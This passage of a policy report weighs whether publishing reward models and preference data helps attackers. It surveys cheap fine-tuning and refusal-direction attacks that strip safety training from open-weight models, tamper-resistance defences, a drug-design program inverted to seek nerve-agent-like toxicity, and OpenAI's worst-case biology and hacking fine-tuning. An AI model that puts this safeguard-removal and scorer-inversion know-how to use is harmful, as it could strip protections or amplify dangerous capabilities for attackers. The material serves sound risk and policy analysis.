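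These results seem to conflict with the finding that reversed preference training is unreliable. In HarmRLVR too, DPO on harmful answers succeeded only 42% of the time on one model, which often repeated the request instead of answering it. The results may differ because Yoon and colleagues' better answers were close to what the models already produced, so training only had to make refusals rarer, whereas harmful answers from another source are unlike what a safety-trained model usually writes.

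Developers can also remove safety fine-tuning by accident. When Yoon and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on harmless requests that it had wrongly refused, its needless refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, as intended, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 11% to 87%. Screening preference datasets for dangerous text before release would not catch data like this, and blocking such data would also block ordinary work on over-cautious models.

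### What the alternatives cost

The table lists the main results. "Reward data" in the last column means a published reward model or published preference labels.

| Year and study | Models | Data needed | Money or computing time | Result | Released reward data used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat | 10 harmful examples | Under $0.20 for GPT-3.5 | Both answered most harmful prompts | No |
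| 2023, Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat up to 70 billion parameters, Mixtral | Fine-tuning examples | Under $200, one graphics processor | Largest model refused about 1% | No |
| 2024, *Badllama 3* | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | Fine-tuning examples | Under $0.50 and under $2.50 | Both lost their safety fine-tuning | No |
| 2024, refusal direction | Open-weight chat models | Prompts without answers | No training | Models mostly stopped refusing | No |
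| 2025, Liu and colleagues (HarmRLVR) | Five open-weight models, 7 to 8 billion | 64 prompts without answers | – | 96% success | No, a judge model |
| February 2026, Russinovich and colleagues | 15 open-weight models, 7 to 20 billion | 1 prompt | – | All 15 lost safety training | No, a judge model |
| May 2026, Yoon and colleagues | Four OpenAI models | 10 harmless pairs | $0.10 to $1.70 | 55% to 82% success | No, the team made its own pairs |

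The two entries without a price involve reinforcement learning, which takes more computing than imitation because the model has to keep writing new answers. A hobbyist could still do it. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) ran similar attacks on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with four consumer graphics cards.

The success rates in different rows aren't comparable because the studies used different prompts and judges, but the costs are so low that the differences hardly matter. If removing a model's safeguards costs two dollars, a free reward model can save an attacker at most two dollars. It saves even less for an attacker using reinforcement learning, who could instead download a free chat model and write it a page of grading instructions. A reward model of the same size would cost almost as much to run.

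Some of these experiments did use other published safety material, such as the 64 prompts in HarmRLVR, which came from a public safety benchmark. But Microsoft needed only one mild prompt, so withholding such lists would also achieve little. Henderson and colleagues concluded from their own attack that companies should instead share their safety mechanisms, so that customers could restore a model's safeguards after fine-tuning it.

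### Is a judge model a released reward signal?

One objection is that the judge in these experiments, an open-weight chat model, is itself a published scorer. It can tell a harmful answer from a refusal partly because its developer trained it on preference data, so the attackers still relied indirectly on reward data.

HarmRLVR used Qwen3-8B as its judge, so its attack depended on the release of a chat model, not a reward model. Qwen3-8B is an ordinary safety-trained model that anyone can download, and its safety training didn't prevent it from grading harmful answers for an attacker. It was also one of the five models attacked, so in that case the same model was both target and scorer. A developer who withholds a reward model but publishes the chat model trained with it has therefore withheld the one less useful to an attacker. To keep such scorers from attackers, developers would have had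 to stop releasing capable chat models years ago.

A specialised scorer might be more accurate than a general judge and so produce a more harmful model, but there is little room for improvement in removing refusals. When Liu and colleagues swapped their judge for another general model, the success rate on one target fell from 97% to 94%. Even a perfect scorer could raise the higher rate by only three points.

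Specialised scorers aren't always better either. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on harmless tasks such as school science questions, then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions often replied with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, marked many of these replies as unsafe. The less coherent a model's text became, the more of it the classifier flagged. Someone who trained a model to be marked "unsafe" by this classifier as often as possible might well end up with one that writes single letters. Publishing a scorer doesn't remove this same over-optimisation problem.

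Accurate harm scorers are also already public. Safety researchers commonly use StrongREJECT, which comes with a small fine-tuned scoring model and rates from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) chose it for *TamperBench* because it agrees with human raters better than the alternatives. An attacker wouldn't need to invert it, because it already gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Each further release of this kind therefore adds little to what is already online, although Shevlane and Dafoe warn against making that comparison when a whole field is setting its rules.

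The objection is strongest where it is easy to judge whether a model has complied but hard to judge whether its answer is correct. An 8-billion-parameter judge model can detect that an answer to a chemistry question is direct and detailed, but it probably can't determine whether the procedure would work. A scorer trained on specialists' grades might be able to determine that.

### If cheap attacks stopped working

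All these prices apply only while safety training remains easy to undo. Researchers are trying to make tamper-resistant models, which keep their safeguards when someone retrains or edits them. If the researchers succeeded, the cheap methods would fail, and an attacker might need the larger and better datasets that developers publish.

So far, most defences have done much worse in other teams' tests than in their inventors' own. Researchers often measure a defence by how many training steps it withstands, each step being a small adjustment of the parameters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred steps, while ordinary safety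 fine-tuning fails within dozens.

In the broadest comparison, Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 variations of each attack on each model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale. Smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 or more.

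They then applied seven defences themselves, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks without badly damaging the model. A defence called TAR lowered the worst-case score of one published model by 0.12, but that model's general test score had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. Defences did better against a much milder attack. With careful tuning, one cut the harmfulness of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. That could protect against accidents, but an attacker has no reason to choose the milder attack.

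Reward-driven attacks are also harder to defend against, because most defences target imitation. Liu and colleagues found that one such defence reduced the success rate of imitation by 15 percentage points but that of HarmRLVR by only 7. Cao designed a defence against reinforcement learning that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests in a few uninformative words, always in much the same way. If every answer in a group is an equally useless refusal, they all get the same score, so there is no better answer for training to reinforce. In Cao's own tests, on three models and two kinds of harm, the defended models' harmfulness stayed at or below 2 out of 10 after 200 steps, while undefended models reached 7 to 9 within 50. Each kind of harm needed its own defensive training. An attacker could presumably also start by training the model to imitate harmful answers from elsewhere, which doesn't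 depend on variety in the model's own answers.

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to stop a model's safety from depending on a few components, which is the weakness that removing the refusal direction exploits. Their method repeatedly switches off the parts of the model most responsible for refusing and retrains the rest to take over. In tests on four models, it cut the success of some attacks by up to 90% and made removing a single direction much less effective. It isn't designed to stop fine-tuning, so the cheapest methods in the table would remain available.

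Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has produced the most durable results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts about dual-use biology from the pre-training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models learned little about the subject and showed no loss of ability elsewhere. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with other defences withstood. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the finding as progress towards safer open-weight models.

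The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so it can't help with the many models already released.

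Preference data might become valuable to attackers if such defences spread. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and say it is unclear whether finding enough training data would be a real obstacle. If it were, a large collection of harmful answers would save an attacker some effort. Variety would help too, as when harmful samples from a new source defeated Representation Noising. But today's safety datasets look far too small and too shallow to work against a filtered model. Assuming 200 tokens each, the roughly 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs in BeaverTails would come to 20 million tokens, a fifteenth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and few of the pairs concern specialised biology. The hypothetical dataset in Case B, with expert-level answers, would be a greater concern.

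### Repairing a corrupted model

In theory, a reward can train a behavior or its opposite equally well, so reversing HarmRLVR's scores should undo the damage. Liu and colleagues tested this by rewarding refusals on the same 64 prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Conversation quality before, out of 10 | Conversation quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, without dedicated safety training | 29% | 0.4% | 7.2 | 6.4 |
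| Llama 3, after the HarmRLVR attack | 97% | 96% | 7.7 | 2.7 |

The reversed reward made DeepSeek's model safe with a modest loss of quality. It barely changed how often the corrupted Llama model gave harmful answers, and it ruined that model's ability to converse. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that safety is easier to destroy than to restore. One possible reason is that when a model never refuses, the judge has no refusals to reward. DeepSeek's model still refused sometimes, so training could reinforce those refusals.

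That result covers one corrupted model and one repair method. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* found DPO fairly effective at restoring safety, perhaps because DPO supplies refusals from outside instead of waiting for the model to produce them. If that explanation is right, published preference data with good refusals could be more useful for repairing models than for corrupting them. It would help developers who have weakened a model's safety by accident, like the customer trying to reduce needless refusals, but an attacker would have no reason to repair a corrupted model.

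### Willingness and ability

Nearly all the success rates above measure whether a model tries to answer, not whether the answer would help anyone do harm. A small model may provide instructions for a weapon that are entirely wrong.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the two separately and multiply them:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the model's score on harmless multiple-choice questions that test relevant knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The "safety gap" is how much the product of the two changes when someone removes the safeguards.

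Suppose an attack raises compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 95%. A model that gets 40% of the questions right when it complies goes from 2% correct answers to 38%, a gap of 36 points. One that gets 80% right goes from 4% to 76%, a gap of 72 points. The same attack costs about as much in both cases, but the attacker gains twice as much from the second model. Dombrowski and colleagues tested two families of models, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened with size. In one set of tests, they removed the safeguards by training on just 51 harmful requests with answers.

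The measure is rough. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random would get 25% right and still show a gap of more than 22 points. Answering a quiz question is also much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark and warn that publishing one could be a security risk.

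An attack can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests while destroying its general ability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their requirement that a model keep its general knowledge and chose the settings with the highest harmfulness score, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's general test score fell from 59% to 18%. Despite its high harmfulness score, the model would have been a poor assistant for almost any task. With the requirement in place, the chat versions of Llama models sometimes became more harmful than the base models they were built on. The two refused about equally often after the attack, but the chat versions wrote better answers.

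The cheap methods therefore give an attacker the capabilities a model already has, which grow with each better open-weight release, but they don't make the model more expert. An attacker can use methods that cost a dollar or two instead of a published safety reward model that only distinguishes compliance from refusal. The table lists no such cheap substitute for a reward model that could train a model to do a dangerous task better.

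## Reward signals that carry rare expertise

A reward model can help someone acquire a dangerous skill only if it recognises good work that the model being trained can't yet reliably produce. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it. For example, someone who can't work out a safe's combination can still tell whether a given combination opens it.

### How recognition turns into ability

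A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts, and can't tell which attempt is right, is nearly useless for that kind of problem. If a user adds a checker that always recognises a correct solution, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely, so the model may eventually succeed on the first try without a checker. Neither method works if the model never succeeds, because there is no correct attempt to select or reinforce.

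Most scorers make mistakes, and a slightly richer calculation allows for that. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the scores and the true quality is ρ. Picking the highest-scoring of n answers then raises the expected quality by

$$\rho \, \sigma \, m_n$$

where m_n is how far the best of n random draws from a standard bell curve lies above the average. It is about 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20, so drawing two-thirds more answers adds only 15%. The scorer's accuracy and the variety of the model's answers matter much more. A scorer that responds only to confident style would have a ρ near zero for laboratory procedures, and no amount of selection would help. Training against a scorer also tends to lower ρ over time, because of over-optimisation.

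### A drug-design program turned towards poison

The best-known demonstration comes from chemistry. In 2020 a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a conference talk on how someone might misuse drug-design software. The company, based in North Carolina, develops treatments for rare and communicable diseases. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) admit in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that they had never thought about such misuse before.

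The company's program generates new molecules, and separate machine-learning models score each one for useful biological activity and for toxicity. Normally the program favours high activity and low toxicity. The team changed the objective to reward predicted toxicity as well as activity, and steered the search towards compounds similar to a known nerve agent. In under six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the team's threshold. They included that nerve agent, many other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the job ran on a 2015 Mac.

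The generator could already propose plausible molecules, but distinguishing poisons from medicines required the toxicity model. The team rewarded toxicity while keeping the existing reward for activity.

Urbina and colleagues were surprised to find known nerve agents among the 40,000 molecules, because the training data hadn't included any. This is some evidence that the scores tracked real toxicity, but the evidence is limited because the team had steered the search towards one of those agents. The new molecules were also quite unlike the pesticides, pollutants and drugs the toxicity model had learned from, so many of the 40,000 may be much less toxic than predicted.

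Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The company's researchers became uneasy and decided not even to narrow down the list by computer. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of drug-design methods, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program but left open whether the molecules are toxic.

The published article leaves out the details of the scoring, which only the reviewers saw. Ekins, the company's chief executive, later said in a slide presentation that the team had censored the article itself, that the Swiss laboratory had approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers had then cut more. The team proposed that developers of similar models offer access through an online interface and share code and data only on request.

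The data scientist von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that the inversion was easy and thought that this made it unremarkable. Anyone who designs drugs by computer already knew that a program for avoiding toxicity can seek it, he wrote, and could do the same for about $100 of rented computing. He had three further objections:

- No model reliably predicts whether anyone could make a compound at reasonable cost.
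- A weapon needs several other physical properties besides toxicity.
- Existing agents are lethal enough that hardly anyone has a reason to look for new ones.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory often proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

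*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) offers a way to compare these views by describing misuse as a chain of steps. An attacker has to design a compound, obtain the ingredients, make it, scale up production and use it. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the chance of success is 50% for design and 20% for each of five other steps. The overall chance is then 0.016%. A perfect design tool would raise it to 0.032%, so better design can at most double the risk in this example.

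A toxicity scorer helps an attacker even less if they are willing to use a known agent, because its design is already public. The scorer therefore helps with one of the easier steps, while a scorer that could distinguish good laboratory work from bad would help with a harder step.

### A scorer for political persuasion

Persuasion is one skill for which researchers have tested on people how much a scorer helps. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which about 77,000 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for an assigned position, and rated the statements again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive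 effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The team used 56,283 of the conversations to fine-tune GPT-4o as a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move a participant's opinion. At every turn, the language model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. For comparison, the team also trained two open Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

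| Method | Models | Change in persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | Two Llama models | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Reward model picks from 12 replies | Two Llama models | +2.32 |
| Reward model picks from 12 replies | Commercial models, second experiment | −0.08 (could be chance) |
| Reward model picks from 20 replies | Commercial models, third experiment | +0.80 |
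| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | All experiments combined | +2.29 |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025), a press release from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that fine-tuning can make tiny, freely available models as persuasive as huge proprietary ones.

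That wording is a little misleading. Fine-tuning the Llama models on persuasive conversations barely helped. The reward model did help, but it was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model relied on a large one's judgement at every turn. To get a small model that persuades well by itself, someone would have to train it against the reward model, which the team didn't do.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained so little because their extensive training makes their replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose between (σ in the formula is small). They also compared only replies written under the same instructions, and expect that choosing between replies written under different instructions would work better. Both points suggest that the language models' replies limited the gain, although a more accurate reward model might have helped too.

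A user could get almost the same improvement without the reward model by telling the language model to argue with facts and evidence. The two gains probably add up, since the team tested the reward model with all its sets of instructions, but they also overlap. Choosing replies with the reward model raised the density of factual claims in the Llama models' conversations by 1.15 claims on average, so part of what it had learned from 56,283 conversations can be stated in one sentence of instructions. It also made the replies slightly less truthful, lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

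These effects are large for a nine-minute chat. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of their initial shift. But they were paid volunteers, and people may be less willing to argue about politics with a chatbot in their own time.

The team has published its code and replication materials. It fine-tuned the reward model through OpenAI's service, which doesn't give customers the parameters, so it had no weights to release. Anyone building an equivalent would need tens of thousands of conversations, with opinions measured before and after each one. Those records are the expensive part, and publishing them would help an imitator much more than publishing the code.

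### Graders for biology and hacking

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made one of the most thorough attempts to train dangerous skills into an open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to make the 120-billion-parameter version as capable as it could in biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker who had specialist skills, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

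OpenAI researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to answer biology questions while browsing the web. The training material included published test sets, private collections, and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model.

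Expert graders were involved mainly in testing. One test used open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a language model graded the answers against detailed rubrics. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

On another test, of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model remained below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the team had created training data specifically for that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. On a separate set of tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 overall.

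OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the fine-tuned models, which the company has not released, were also below "High".

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing. An attacker could remove refusals for a few dollars, and web search is widely available. The expensive specialist training seems to have added little. However, they didn't measure each dataset's contribution separately, and they describe their training data as small and incomplete. They also started from a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which presumably left less room for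 improvement than an attacker would have with a less extensively trained model.

The hacking experiment separates the scorer from the other factors more clearly. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a secret text. The grader only compares two pieces of text. It contains no knowledge of hacking and almost never makes a mistake, so ρ is close to 1.

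Even so, the model improved so little on professional-level puzzles that the change could be chance. In simulated computer networks, neither it nor o3 completed any exercise without hints. It mismanaged its time, made errors with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. A better grader wouldn't fix these failures of general competence. The narrow range of exercises may also have limited the model, since none involved a previously unknown flaw in real software.

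The solve rate rose slowly with more attempts. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

AI agents have become much better at long computer tasks since August 2025, so these failures probably hold attackers back less now. If so, the supply of realistic exercises matters more. A trained reward model would still add little in hacking, because a program can usually check for success.

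### Test sets without the most dangerous content

Part of OpenAI's training material came from a safety project. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which cost over $200,000 to produce. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Researchers use the questions to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to test methods for removing that knowledge. OpenAI instead used the biology and chemistry questions to make gpt-oss more capable.

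WMDP anticipates that someone might repurpose it. A test made of dangerous facts would itself help attackers, so WMDP's questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of those facts. For example, a question may concern published research that comes before the dangerous step. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive material and anything covered by US export controls. WMDP notes that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

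The answer key contains only 8,314 bits of information, or about one kilobyte, because choosing one of four options takes two bits. The questions contain more, but a model trained on them would mostly learn to use what it already knew. That fits OpenAI's modest results, although WMDP was only one part of the training.

The filtering depends on a link between the safe questions and the hazardous knowledge. WMDP predicts that a model made to forget the neighbouring knowledge will also forget much of the hazardous knowledge. If forgetting spreads in this way, learning might too, and a reward model trained only on the safe questions could become better at judging answers to the hazardous ones.

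Campbell and colleagues tested a similar possibility with models that predict a numerical property. They treated the highest values as sensitive and removed those examples from the training data. The models still extrapolated into the missing range, much as the toxicity model gave extreme scores to nerve agents it had never seen. Keeping the sensitive examples but adding random errors to them worked better, because the errors made predictions in that range unreliable. The experiments used artificial data and a harmless property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, so they show less about real toxicity data.

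Adding errors makes it harder for chemists to keep dangerous compounds out of medicines, because they need accurate toxicity predictions to do so. Campbell and colleagues aim to stop only individuals and small groups, because a government could measure the true values again.

### Case C: a scorer trained on specialists' grades

The reward model in Case C was trained on specialists' grades of thousands of answers to problems in hazardous biology. How useful it would be to a malicious user depends first on how much it learned from those grades.

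Five thousand grades on a ten-point scale hold at most about 17,000 bits, or roughly a page of text. The rest of the reward model's ability comes from the language model it was built on, which an attacker may already be able to download. The grades can still be valuable if they distinguish the few sound answers from many that only look sound, which an ordinary judge model might be unable to do.

The specialists graded written answers, though, and a procedure that reads well can still fail in the laboratory. A reward model trained on experimental results would be more worrying, because it could contain knowledge that no specialist had when the work began. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026), a review of the risks, describes specialised biological models that increasingly predict outcomes researchers once had to establish by trial and error.

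The attacker's own model matters as much as the reward model. If the attacker's model never produces a workable answer, there is nothing to reward, and if it already performs at expert level, the grades can't add much. The reward model would be most useful with a model that sometimes succeeds but can't distinguish its successes from its failures. More open-weight models will reach that stage as they improve, so a reward model that seems harmless when the lab publishes it could become useful to an attacker a year later.

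An attacker would also need problems to train a model on. A fixed test like WMDP can grade answers only to its own questions, whereas a reward model can score answers to new questions, including ones written by a chatbot. A reward model could also help someone who never trains a model. They could ask an existing one for a dozen answers and keep the one with the highest score, as the persuasion researchers did.

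An attacker could use Case C's scorer without flipping its sign or reversing any labels, and none of the two-dollar methods for removing refusals would supply the specialists' judgement. Judging by what WMDP cost, replacing that judgement would take hundreds of thousands of dollars and the cooperation of people with rare skills. Case C is therefore a much stronger candidate for withholding than a scorer that only separates compliance from refusal. The evidence that Case C's scorer would transfer much skill is still weak. Selecting persuasive replies moved opinions by about two extra points, and OpenAI's specialist training added little to what compliance and web search provided.

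Before deciding, the lab could train one copy of a capable open-weight model against its reward model and another against an ordinary judge model, then ask the specialists to grade both copies' answers to new problems without knowing which copy wrote which answer. If the first copy earned higher scores from the reward model but no better grades from the specialists, it would have learned mainly to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the specialists also graded it higher, the reward model can pass on some of their skill.

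## How the life sciences have handled dangerous but publishable results

A lab that found its reward model could pass on specialist skill would have to publish it, withhold it or share it with selected users. Biologists have faced the same choice since 2001. They have nearly always published, and their one big attempt to share results selectively failed in about three months. US officials then began reviewing experiments before they start rather than papers once they are finished, and in July 2026 the government banned federal funding for some of those experiments.

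### From mousepox to the Fink report

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues reported in the *Journal of Virology* that a modified mousepox virus had unexpectedly killed mice that are normally resistant to mousepox. Mousepox doesn't harm people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics worried that the same technique might make smallpox deadlier. Holtcamp (2012) points out in *One Study, Two Paths* that neither the researchers nor the journal's editors could see classified information about the spread of smallpox stocks, so they were poorly placed to judge the danger.

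Three years later a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It defined dual-use research in biology as work that someone could misapply to do substantial damage to health, farming, the environment, the economy or national security. It also listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve a closer look before anyone starts them: those that would defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen resist useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it evade detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon.

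The Fink report recommended that universities' existing biosafety committees do the first review, and left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. Few institutions adopted this recommendation. Ronald Atlas, who helped write the report, told Holtcamp eight years later that the committees considered laboratory accidents but not misuse. In a survey of 400 life-science journals, 155 replied, and only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

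The US government set up a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose members include biologists and security experts. Its first case, in 2005, was a paper by government scientists who had reconstructed the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The board quickly supported publication, with little public debate (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014, *Restricted Science*). Also in 2005, the health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish an analysis of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway and argued in an editorial that people should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes them safer.

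### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The true death rate may have been lower, because mild cases often go unreported. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

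The government asked the advisory board for its opinion, and in December 2011 all 23 members voted that the journals should publish the findings only after removing the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought that benefits such as new vaccines and better monitoring of birds didn't justify the risk that somebody would use the papers to make a weapon. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair said people with a legitimate need to know should still get the details.

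*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project on these grounds after the authors had submitted them. The board had no legal power, but the authors and both journals agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government write a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January 2012, a group of 39 flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted a year.

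The agreement didn't last nearly as long. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The board met again in March, after both teams revised their papers and added information about how well the viruses spread. The board voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Both papers appeared within a few months.

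The board's members had come to think that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. Fouchier had encouraged the first impression by describing his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that the board also reversed its position because there was no good international way to send the details to the people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on".

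Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries could see the details, check their backgrounds, and stop them from passing the details on. Many of the people who most needed the information worked in countries where H5N1 was killing poultry, so a list of approved readers drawn up in Washington would have caused diplomatic trouble too. Holtcamp adds that controls on research could undermine cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons. There were also few legal means of restricting the work. Since 1985 US policy has been to leave federally funded basic research unrestricted unless it is classified, and the US can't classify the work of a Dutch laboratory. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his final version to *Science*, and it granted him one.

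Nobody tested selective sharing. The board recommended it before any institution existed that could do it, and the government then had about three months to create one.

Scientists criticised the outcome from both directions. The microbiologist Richard Ebright thought nobody should have done the experiments, and that researchers left to themselves would disregard the public interest. Many virologists thought both the work and its publication should have gone ahead without interference. Two years later, Ehrlich wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since. That is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because very few people would have had both the skill and the wish to misuse them.

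In 2013, researchers at California's public health department announced in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, against which existing antitoxins seemed not to work. After consulting federal agencies, they withheld its genetic sequence pending a treatment. This was easy to arrange because one laboratory held the information and there was a clear condition for releasing it. But withholding the sequence also made the claim hard for outsiders to check. When other laboratories eventually tested the toxin, an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and the sequence is now public.

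### US policy since 2012

The US government had no general policy on such research when the H5N1 dispute began. The advisory board had proposed one in 2007, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the board was still waiting for an official response when the H5N1 papers arrived in late 2011. The government has rewritten its rules several times since.

| Date | Measure | Research affected | What happened next |
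|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use policy | Federally funded work on 15 pathogens and toxins that might have any of seven effects | Extended to universities' own oversight in 2014 |
| February 2013 | Health department's H5N1 framework | Work that might let H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | Extended to another bird flu, H7N9, in August 2013 |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Ended in December 2017 |
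| December 2017 | Review framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Work expected to create or use such pathogens | Replaced by the 2024 policy |
| May 2024 | Combined policy on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens | A broader range of federally funded experiments | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Suspended funding until a new policy was ready |
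| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | Replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 rules |

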